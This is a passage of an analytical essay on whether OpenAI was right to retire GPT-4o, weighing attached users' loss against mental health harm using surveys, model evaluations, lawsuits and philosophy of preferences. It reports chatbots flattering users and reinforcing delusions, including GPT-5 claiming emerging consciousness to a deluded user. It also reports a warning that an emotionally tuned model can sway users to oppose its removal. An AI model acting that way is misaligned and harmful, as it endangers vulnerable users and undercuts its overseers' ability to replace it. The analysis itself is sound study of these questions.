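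A better study would follow the same people over time. A company that had already decided to retire a model could remove it for a randomly chosen half of its users two months before the rest, and survey both halves before the removal and several times during those two months. Comparing their answers would show how much losing the model hurt and whether the hurt was fading. The company could keep surveying both groups after everyone had lost access. Because the early group would lose two months with the model, the company should use only volunteers and exclude anyone it had reason to think was at risk. This would leave out some of the people with the most to lose, but the results would still be far more informative than posts under a hashtag.

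### Willingness to pay

Even a good measure of distress is hard to weigh against harm to someone else. A company may know that its users' sadness rose by ten points on a scale without knowing what they would have given up to avoid it. Economists usually handle this by asking people to make trade-offs.

The obvious way to measure users' loss is in money. People who kept a $20 subscription only for GPT-4o valued it at $20 a month or more, but their payments don't show how much more. A survey can ask for the highest price they would pay, but the answer depends on income as well as loss. Someone living on disability benefits might offer $15 for the only conversation they have all day, while a well-paid programmer offers $100 for a slight convenience. Asking how much the company would have to pay users to give the model up for a month avoids part of this problem, because a poor person can name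 a high sum. But people can name any figure they like when the question is hypothetical. The company would learn more by making real offers to a small sample and seeing who accepts.

### Discrete choice experiments and acceptable risk

Medical researchers often use risk in place of money. This suits the GPT-4o case well, because the argument for withdrawing the model is that it endangers some of its users. The usual tool is a *discrete choice experiment*, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products that differ in several features at once. It can yield a *maximum acceptable risk*, the highest chance of a stated harm that a person would accept to obtain or keep a stated benefit. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, explain the calculation, which goes roughly as follows:

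1. Researchers pick the features that matter, such as how well a drug works and how likely it is to cause a serious side effect, and give each feature several levels.
2. Each person sees a series of choices. Drug A might work better but carry a 6% risk, while drug B works less well and carries a 3% risk.
3. From the pattern of choices, the researchers estimate a *preference weight* for each level, a number showing how much it attracts people or puts them off.
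4. They then find the risk that would exactly cancel the attraction of the benefit.

If every extra percentage point of risk puts people off equally, and the starting risk is zero, the last step is a simple division:

maximum acceptable risk = (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome) ÷ (loss of value per percentage point of risk)

In an example from Fairchild and colleagues, raising a risk from 0% to 15% reduces value by 7.5 units, or half a unit per percentage point. A benefit worth 5 units would then justify a risk of up to 10%.

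The maximum acceptable risk changes a lot if people do not mind each percentage point equally. Fairchild and colleagues also give weights for people who mind the first few points most and for people who mind the last few most. With the same total of 7.5 units and the same benefit of 5, the maximum acceptable risk is 4.5% for the first group and about 12% for the second. Researchers therefore need to test several risk levels close to the real one. If a chatbot's real risk is well below 1%, they can learn little about it from choices between 5% and 10%.

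Fairchild and colleagues' main warning is about products with more than one risk. In the simple example, people might accept a 10% chance of either of two side effects they dislike equally, but they would not accept a 10% chance of each, because either risk alone would offset the whole benefit. They might accept a 5% chance of each. Similarly, users who would tolerate a certain chance of becoming dependent, or a certain chance of becoming delusional, might not accept a chatbot that carries both risks.

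### Multiple sclerosis patients and natalizumab

Natalizumab is an effective drug for multiple sclerosis, but it can lead to a rare brain infection that kills about a fifth of those who get it and seriously disables many survivors. In *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* (2013), Tur, Tintoré and colleagues surveyed 114 patients taking it at a hospital in Barcelona and 22 who were starting milder first-line drugs or switching between them. They used a simpler method than a discrete choice experiment, asking patients how willing they would be to continue with a drug at five levels of yearly risk, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (without any doubt).

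| Yearly risk of a serious side effect | Patients on natalizumab | Patients on first-line drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 600,000 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 50 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The patients on natalizumab accepted more risk at every level. Tur and colleagues could not tell why. People who tolerate risk may be more likely to start such a drug, or people may come to tolerate risk once they depend on one. They saw a hint of adaptation among patients whose own risk was still low. Among them, carriers of the virus that causes the infection, whose risk would rise with longer treatment, accepted more risk than non-carriers.

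Surprisingly, patients with worse disability or more frequent relapses were no more willing to accept risk. Among those taking natalizumab, people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry, accepted more risk. Willingness to accept risk is therefore an imperfect sign of how much someone needs the product. Patients also disagreed widely. At a risk of 1 in 100, the natalizumab patients' mean score was 4.3 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so some were ready to continue while others wanted to stop at once.

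GPT-4o's attached users would probably accept more risk than other ChatGPT users too, and the reason would again be unclear. The reason matters more in their case because OpenAI may have helped produce the attachment, which affects whether the measured loss should count in full. The scores are also limited because the patients did not have to choose between two drugs. They show how willingness falls as risk rises, but not how much risk the benefit is worth.

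### A survey for GPT-4o's users

A discrete choice experiment could provide that figure for a chatbot. Each question would offer two subscriptions, built from features like these:

| Feature | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o; its successor; a successor tuned to GPT-4o's style that keeps the user's saved memories |
| Yearly chance that using it leads to a mental health crisis needing hospital care | 1, 5, 20 or 50 in 10,000 |
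| Price per month | $10, $20 or $40 |
| Guaranteed access | 3 months, 1 year or 3 years |

As an invented example, suppose the answers showed that people valued GPT-4o 1.2 units more than the ordinary successor. Suppose also that a model's value to them fell by 0.4 units for each extra 1 in 1,000 of annual risk, and by 0.05 units for each extra dollar a month. The users would then accept an extra risk of up to 3 in 1,000 a year, or pay up to $24 more a month, to keep GPT-4o. If the tuned successor were worth 0.7 units more than the ordinary one, GPT-4o's advantage over it would be only 0.5 units. The users would then accept an extra risk of at most 1.25 in 1,000 a year, or pay at most $10 more a month. The company could compare these results to see how much of the loss a better replacement would prevent.

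The survey would need a random sample of everyone who had used GPT-4o in the past few months, including people who never posted about it and people who had since stopped using it. The company should report heavy and light users separately, because an average across both would hide the attached minority.

Some people would choose GPT-4o every time, whatever the risk. They might value it that much, not believe the risk applied to them, or be trying to save the model by influencing the result. The researchers could include a few questions in which GPT-4o came with no extra risk, and others in which the risk was extremely high, to check whether people were paying attention to the risk. If many were not, the company should publish how many, and should not use their answers to calculate a maximum acceptable risk.

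The answers would also cover only risks that people accept for themselves. If attached users say they would accept a risk of 3 in 1,000, that does not give them the right to impose it on others who use the same app. Asking someone in the middle of a delusion how much risk of delusion they would accept is also not much use. The company would still need a separate estimate of the real risk, including any harm from heavy use, to tell whether the model exceeded the acceptable level.

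### Lost benefit, grief and disrupted work

A single figure for loss combines different kinds of loss that last for different lengths of time. Someone who used GPT-4o to manage chronic pain goes without that help for as long as nothing else provides it. Someone who thought of the model as a friend may also grieve. Someone who had built a business process around it has to rebuild the process, which may take weeks but eventually ends.

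| Loss | How long it is likely to last | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit the model provided | Until an equally good substitute exists | A better replacement, or continued access |
| Grief at the withdrawal | Unknown; at least several weeks for some people | Notice, a chance to say goodbye, human support |
| Disruption of work | Until the user has adapted their prompts and habits | A period with both models available, and exportable records |

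People often suffer more than one of these losses. In Wu's sample, 63% of the posts that cited personalised support and a shared history of work also cited trust or a continuing relationship. Survey questions should still cover each loss separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In Lai's sample, a user who had named their chatbot Hugh wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." A month's notice would have given this user that chance, but it would do little for someone who needed the model's help every day.

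The distinction also affects whether to keep a model, because the two losses grow differently over time. For example, a user might lose a benefit worth $10 a month and feel grief equivalent to a single loss of $200. The lost benefit comes to $60 over six months, which is less than a third of the grief, but to $360 over three years, which is more than the grief. Keeping the model preserves the monthly benefit, but may only postpone the grief if the company is going to retire the model eventually. Postponement could reduce the grief if the user's attachment fades in the meantime, or increase it if the attachment deepens. To find out which is happening, a company would need to ask the same users again after six months.

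## Measuring the harm a model does across its users

The loss that attached users would suffer is a reason to keep a model. The main reason to withdraw it is its excess harm compared with whatever its users would switch to. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

excess harm per year = number of users × (yearly harm rate on the old model − yearly harm rate on the alternative)

For example, suppose 300,000 people use an old model, and it causes a mental health crisis in 5 out of every 10,000 of them each year, or 150 crises in total. If the alternative causes 3 per 10,000, withdrawing the old model prevents 60 crises a year, not 150. If the two rates are the same, withdrawal prevents none, even if the individual cases are terrible.

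The harm rates are hard to estimate because many people would become ill whether or not they used a chatbot. Roughly 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so a group of 300,000 would include about 80 new cases a year even if GPT-4o had no effect on anyone. The model would add about 8 cases a year if it raised the risk by a tenth, and about 80 if it doubled the risk. The published evidence does not rule out either figure.

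### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025, the day before Altman's question session, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column of the table multiplies those percentages by the 800 million weekly users that Altman had recently reported, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

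| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last row relates to what OpenAI calls *emotional reliance*, meaning attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Some people appear in more than one row.

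These numbers are large, but we can learn very little about GPT-4o from them. They cover everyone who used ChatGPT, and by October most people were using GPT-5. They also measure signs of distress, whatever caused it. Someone who was suicidal before opening the app counts towards the 0.15% whether ChatGPT makes them worse, helps them or has no effect.

The estimates may also include many false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis. A system that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995 would produce an estimate of 0.07%, and 3 of the 7 flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

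Other chatbots seem to have similar users. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) mentions that another team found comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, though the definitions differ.

The estimates give a rough idea of how many people a model could help or hurt by the way it responds. At the average rate, 300,000 GPT-4o users would include about 210 with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The true number could be much higher, because many of the people who deliberately chose GPT-4o wanted it for emotional conversations.

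### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o

The best available substitute for the difference between the two harm rates is a comparison of how the models respond to people in trouble. In the same post, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in all three areas.

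| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired responses | Number in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 |

OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind these reductions. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 60% of responses to 37%, or from 10% to 6%. The company also chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the rates would not apply to ordinary use. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people choosing at random. Not every bad response harms someone, so 39% fewer bad responses may not mean 39% fewer people harmed.

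The post also reports a larger change on an automated test of more than 1,000 mental health conversations. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% with the August version of GPT-5 to 92% with the October version. This result is easy to misread because the comparison does not include GPT-4o. If anything, it suggests that the model OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users in August 2025 was itself poor at handling these conversations.

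The company had been more positive about that model at the time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in late August, said that GPT-5 had reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The company later estimated that the October update had cut poor responses in real mental health conversations by a further 65%. It is a mistake to combine these two figures with each other or compare them with the clinicians' figure, because all three come from different conversations, graded in different ways. Compounding the two reductions would give a total of about 74%, almost twice what the clinicians found.

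All of these figures also come from a company reporting on its own product. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

### Independent tests

Three independent teams have compared GPT-4o with newer OpenAI models, and their results are less uniform.

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that expressed symptoms of psychosis and 79 similar ones that did not. In late August 2025, they sent each message once to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated how appropriate the replies were. The odds of a worse rating were 14 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the others with GPT-4o, 9 times as high with the paid version of GPT-5, and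 43 times as high with the free version.

The gap between GPT-4o and paid GPT-5 could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 6 to 37 for GPT-4o and 4 to 21 for GPT-5. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they saw no difference between the two (*ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, 2026). But with only 79 psychotic messages, the study could have missed a real improvement of the size OpenAI reported.

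In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each of 14 conversations, on subjects such as grief, self-harm and romantic attachment to the chatbot. GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities and combined the scores into a weighted total.

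| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all six | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

GPT-5-mini was significantly better than GPT-4o at detecting danger and significantly worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. The differences in empathy and total score were not statistically significant. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. But when the user was having panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored only 7.64.

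Which model is safer overall therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Keeman and Keeman gave noticing a crisis a weight of 30% and avoiding unsafe advice 20%, but still found no significant difference in the total. They had no human ratings to check the scores against, and one of them founded the company that makes the scoring software. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the models paying GPT-4o users were likely to move to. As for empathy, attached users may have been missing something real that the scoring did not cover, such as a style or sense of humour.

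Most delusions linked to chatbots develop over conversations far longer than ten messages. To imitate such a conversation, a researcher working with Nicholls and colleagues spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. The team then gave the transcript to five models as if it were their own earlier conversation, and followed it with more messages from Lee, such as one about his plan to stop taking his psychiatric medication. They also tried the messages with half the transcript and with none. Raters who did not know which model had written a response scored its risk from 0 to 3.

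| Model | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 |

GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 without the transcript to 2.12 with all of it, whereas GPT-5.2 became slightly safer. The test used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, before the updates that made the model more sycophantic, so it may understate the risk of the version people became attached to. The researchers collected only one response to each message, but that can't explain such a wide gap between the two groups of models.

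The chatbot in Lee's September 2025 transcript was GPT-5, the first replacement for GPT-4o. It took the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation, so GPT-5 could evidently feed a delusion too.

The date of the comparison therefore matters a lot. In August 2025, moving people from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may have prevented little harm. By February 2026 the alternative was GPT-5.2, which seems much safer in long conversations, so GPT-4o's excess harm had probably grown even if the model itself was no worse. Rerouting sensitive messages should have reduced that excess by making GPT-4o less dangerous in the app than in tests run through the API.

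### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Testing a model's responses cannot show how they affect the people who read them. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab investigated those effects in two studies begun in late 2024. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, in which researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each with a different combination of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). All the groups used GPT-4o. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

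After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Voice users did a little better than text users, although this advantage faded with heavy use. In the clearest pattern, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people.

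A company can learn little from the trial about whether to withdraw GPT-4o. Every participant used that model, so the researchers couldn't compare it with another. *Optimising for Flourishing*, a paper on how to measure AI's effect on people's lives, points out that the trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain the average changes. The researchers also didn't control how long people used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people having a bad month may have used it more. Three OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

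The study was too small to detect the most serious harms. At the ordinary rate of new psychotic disorders, there would be about a 2% chance of even one case among 981 people in four weeks. The average participant also spent only 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user 28 minutes, far less than the very long sessions described in reports of delusions.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to detect emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. It also compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of other voice users. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend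 and to say that changes to it would distress them.

If harm is concentrated in the same way, a company should estimate excess harm separately for light and heavy users and then add the results. Suppose the excess harm rate is zero among 270,000 light users and 20 in 10,000 among 30,000 heavy users. The total is 60 crises a year, the same as in the first example, but the company could prevent all of them by changing what happens to a tenth of its users.

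*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a small trial that did include people who didn't use a chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This is mildly reassuring about typical users, but the average effect could also be near zero if the model helped some people a lot and harmed others just as much.

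### Lawsuits and case collections

Most of the public evidence against GPT-4o consists of individual cases. According to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, the Human Line Project had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns. In at least one case, a user had killed someone else.

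Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled consumers about the risks. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI answered that it had added protections such as parental controls and break reminders. By then it also faced dozens of private suits and one from British Columbia, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

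Cases like these can show a mechanism, as case reports in medicine do, especially when the chat logs survive. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot told her at one point that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also told her that she was not crazy and that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". These replies show how a chatbot might strengthen a delusion. But she had also gone days without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

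Cases cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or how many cases went unreported. They also cannot easily show that GPT-4o was worse than other models. It was ChatGPT's default for most of the time it was available, so it would appear in most cases even if all models were equally dangerous. That could also explain its 81% share of the chats that Moore and colleagues analysed. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of similar people's ordinary chats used GPT-4o at the time. The state suits are even less specific to GPT-4o, since they concern ChatGPT as a whole and most came eight months after GPT-4o had left the app.

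Hospital records don't depend on people coming forward, but they have the same gap. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and identified 28 patients with AI-related psychosis. It was a first episode for 17 of them, and in 18 the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing problem. Most cases came after GPT-4o's release, but that period covers more than half of the 40 months searched, and chatbots had far more users by then.

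Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that a Danish team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. The team found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, including 11 with worse delusions, and 32 who had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and most of the patients may never have used one.

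### Where users go instead

The alternative in the formula is whatever people switch to, which may not be the model the company recommends. GPT-4o's users could stay on a paid plan with GPT-5.2, drop to free ChatGPT, move to a competitor, or keep using GPT-4o through the API.

If harm rises in proportion to the risk scores from Nicholls and colleagues, and everyone who leaves GPT-5.2 goes to Grok, then roughly 78% of GPT-4o's users would have to switch to Grok before the average risk was as high as it had been on GPT-4o. That many are unlikely to have switched, so withdrawing GPT-4o probably reduced the average risk.

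Who leaves may matter more than the average, though. Someone deep in a delusion has a strong reason to reject a model whose replies cast doubt on it and look for one whose replies support it. If most of the people at risk leave and most of the others stay, withdrawal could prevent much less harm than we would estimate from the overall numbers. People who rebuild GPT-4o through the API also lose ChatGPT's rerouting and may be worse off than before. Even those who cancelled a subscription but stayed with ChatGPT may have been worse off in August 2025, when Shen and colleagues found the free version did worse than GPT-4o.

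A company could learn a good deal by asking departing users where they are going. It would get a better answer by surveying them again a month later, since some people try several services before settling on one.

### Harm from the withdrawal itself

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people directly. Do and colleagues found that suicidal expression rose in online forums just after companies changed or ended chatbots. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who was herself attached to GPT-4o, told the Journal that removing it could lead to suicides. Nobody has published a count of crises caused by GPT-4o's retirement.

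The harm from withdrawing a model comes mostly at the start, while the benefit builds up over time. If a withdrawal prevents 60 crises a year but triggers 30 in the first weeks, it will have prevented more than it caused only after six months. As with grief, keeping the model longer might only have postponed many of those 30.

Some users may also lose protection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Estrella says something similar about GPT-4o. A fair harm rate should subtract the crises a model prevents, for both the old model and the alternative. Like the lawsuits, these accounts are individual cases with no comparison group, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind as proof and dismiss the other as anecdote.

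### Harm to other people

Some of the alleged victims never used ChatGPT. Florida alleges that the chatbot aided mass shooters, and its complaint cites the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people for violent felony charges in a year. She said a chatbot had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime.

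According to the psychiatrist, a chatbot had worsened the delusions of two in 30 violent defendants. This figure cannot be used to estimate the share of chatbot users who become violent, which must be far smaller. A company should still include the victims of this violence in its total harm, but a survey of users would miss them.

It is less clear how much of this harm withdrawing GPT-4o would stop. A model that challenges delusions may help someone who would otherwise become more paranoid and attack a neighbour. If someone who is not deluded asks for help planning an attack, the outcome depends on whether the model refuses and whether anyone notices. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who can ban the user or contact the police. That safeguard doesn't depend on which model people choose.

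### A study that could settle causation

López González describes three ways that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco think heavy chatbot use may be related to psychosis. It may be a symptom, it may cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or it may make an illness start sooner or become more severe. Only the last two count as harm done by the chatbot. The psychiatrists and colleagues at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories, which should show whether heavy use began before or after the symptoms. The comparison will not show how the same patients would have fared with a different model.

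Researchers could find that out by assigning models at random, using the same kind of staggered switch that could measure users' loss. A randomly chosen group would move to a model that the company believes is safer a few months before everyone else. Nobody would get a more dangerous model than they already had. Researchers would then compare serious outcomes, such as psychiatric admissions, between the two groups, using surveys and the health records of people who agreed to share them.

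The difficulty is the number of people required. For rare outcomes, a standard formula gives the size of each group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% level of significance:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (rate A + rate B) ÷ (rate A − rate B)²

If the yearly rates of crisis were 3 and 2 in 10,000, each group would need about 392,000 people for a year. GPT-4o probably no longer had that many users by early 2026. In August 2025, when GPT-4o was still the default for hundreds of millions of people, OpenAI could have run the study in three months with about 1.6 million people in each group. Instead, it switched everyone to GPT-5 and lost the best chance anyone will have to measure GPT-4o's effects on its users.

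A company with fewer users could study a more common warning sign. If 0.15% of one group and 0.10% of the other showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, about 78,000 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The company would need even fewer if it studied only heavy users, provided the signs were more common among them.

The researchers would have to track people who left the service. Otherwise, withdrawing the model would look safe because the most distressed users had disappeared from the company's data. They should also compare people by the group they started in, whatever they used later. The result would then include the effects of moving to other chatbots and the distress of losing the old model, as well as the difference between the models. Comparing the first few weeks with later months would help separate the initial shock from the lasting effect.

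## Whether attachment created by the product counts in full

A company that had measured its users' loss and the model's excess harm could compare the two directly if it counted every loss in full. Some people would object that GPT-4o's users wanted to keep it partly because OpenAI had trained it to be hard to give up, and would give that part of the loss less weight or none. Others think that training the model this way gives OpenAI more reason to look after these users.

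### How training could produce the wish to keep a model

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which made answers like the preferred ones more likely. If people chose the more comforting or flattering answer slightly more often, millions of comparisons would have made the model more comforting or flattering, even if nobody intended to make it lovable. "It kept a lot of people glued to it," Munmun De Choudhury, a professor on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Wall Street Journal in the report republished by To Vima.

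The fact that a product was trained to please people isn't enough reason to give their attachment to it less weight. Bakers also adjust recipes to suit their customers, and nobody thinks this makes the customers' disappointment matter less when a bakery closes. Giving the attachment less weight would require some reason to think that people were choosing answers that did not serve them, or that the model changed what they wanted.

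OpenAI admitted that short-term feedback had misled it about the sycophantic update of April 2025. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems trained and deployed with people will change what those people want, whether or not anyone intends it. Keeman and Keeman mention one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. If that happened with GPT-4o, the protest was partly a product of the model's training.

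But friends, teachers and jobs change what people want too. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible changes from manipulation and call for a new field of research on how AI systems change preferences. Philosophers and economists had already suggested several ways to make this distinction, and a company could turn most of them into tests.

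### True, adaptive and laundered preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defends a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy only people's *true preferences*, the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. The preferences they act on, which he calls *manifest preferences*, may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He still insists that what is good for someone depends on their own wants, so a company could not overrule users just because it disapproved of loving a chatbot.

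To apply this, a company could tell users how it trained GPT-4o, how often the model agrees with false statements and how risky it seems, and ask whether they still want it. Someone who valued its praise for their business plan might change their mind after learning that it praised nearly every plan. This information would matter less to the user in Lai's sample who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." It would probably not help someone in the middle of a delusion, who lacks the state of mind that Harsanyi requires.

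Tobacco regulation shows how much such a test can change the result. The US Food and Drug Administration once cut its estimate of the benefits of regulation by 70% to allow for the pleasure smokers would lose. According to AlterNet (2014), critics wanted to apply the cut only to the 9% of smokers who said they would start again knowing what they now know, which would reduce the average cut to about 6%. A company could ask GPT-4o's users the same question, preferably before announcing a retirement, because someone who has just lost a companion might wish they had never met it, even if it had been good for them.

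The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, worries about people who stop wanting what they cannot have. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls these *adaptive preferences* and argues that satisfying them is a poor measure of how well a society treats people.

GPT-4o's protesters went on wanting what they could not have, unlike the fox in the sour grapes fable. But a lonely person may come to prefer a chatbot to human friends because friends seem out of reach, and that could be an adaptive preference. Elster asks whether the person is free to do otherwise and knows it. By that standard, the same attachment is less suspect in someone with an active social life than in someone with nobody else to talk to. This is uncomfortable because the lonely user probably has more to lose.

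Elster also gives more weight to people who have tried both alternatives. A company could therefore ask volunteers to use the new model for a few months, with a guarantee that they can return to the old one. The guarantee matters because people sometimes want something more when they cannot have it. Elster calls this a *counteradaptive* preference. Some users may have wanted GPT-4o more because OpenAI took it away.

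If volunteers came to prefer the new model, they might have learned something about it or merely resigned themselves to it. Elster suggests looking at what happens when they go back. Those who learned something will usually still prefer the new model after using GPT-4o again, whereas resignation tends to disappear once the old option returns. The possibility of resignation can also count against the company. Users' apparent contentment six months after the retirement does not show that they lost nothing, because they may have decided, like the fox with the grapes, that GPT-4o was never that good.

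Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that the problem with adaptation is *covert influence*, meaning that a preference has causes the person is necessarily unaware of. This suggests explaining to users how their attachment probably arose and asking whether they stand by it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) also relies on people's own appraisal, and argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. Anina Lampret, the former family therapist, might well pass this test. She told the Journal that what her AI persona says is "generated for you" and that it is healing, so she seems to know that a machine tailors its replies to her and to value them anyway. However, people are not impartial judges of their own attachments, and they may defend one more firmly when a company is threatening to end it.

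A preference may also be partly sound and partly not. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, proposes trying to "launder" preferences that seem too perverse to deserve any weight, such as a sadist's, by looking at what lies behind them before discarding them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, cites Goodin's point that people's reasons for wanting something are information about how much good it does them. Loving a chatbot is not malicious, but the method is still useful, because a person can want GPT-4o both for its humour and because it never tells them they are wrong.

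The choice survey proposed earlier could measure how much of users' preference comes from uncritical agreement. Suppose users valued GPT-4o 1.2 units more than its successor, but valued a version with the same style that corrected their mistakes only 0.9 units more than the successor. Uncritical agreement would then account for 0.3 units, or a quarter of the preference. The company could leave out that quarter and count the rest. This seems the most practical of the tests because it gives a number and does not require anyone to judge whether a whole relationship is genuine.

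### What the economics of addiction adds

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call someone potentially addicted to a thing if using more of it now leads them to use more later. This covers cocaine, but also work, music, religion and other people. In the simplest version of their model, past use builds up a stock of habit, which fades over time:

change in stock = current use − (rate of fading × stock)

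A larger stock of past use makes further use more attractive and, if the habit is harmful, leaves the person worse off in future. A rational person adds that future harm to the money price to get the *full price*, and continues only if the benefit is worth the full price. If a habit is good for people, the full price is lower than the money price. If attached users weigh their use this way, the strength of their habit is no reason to discount their loss.

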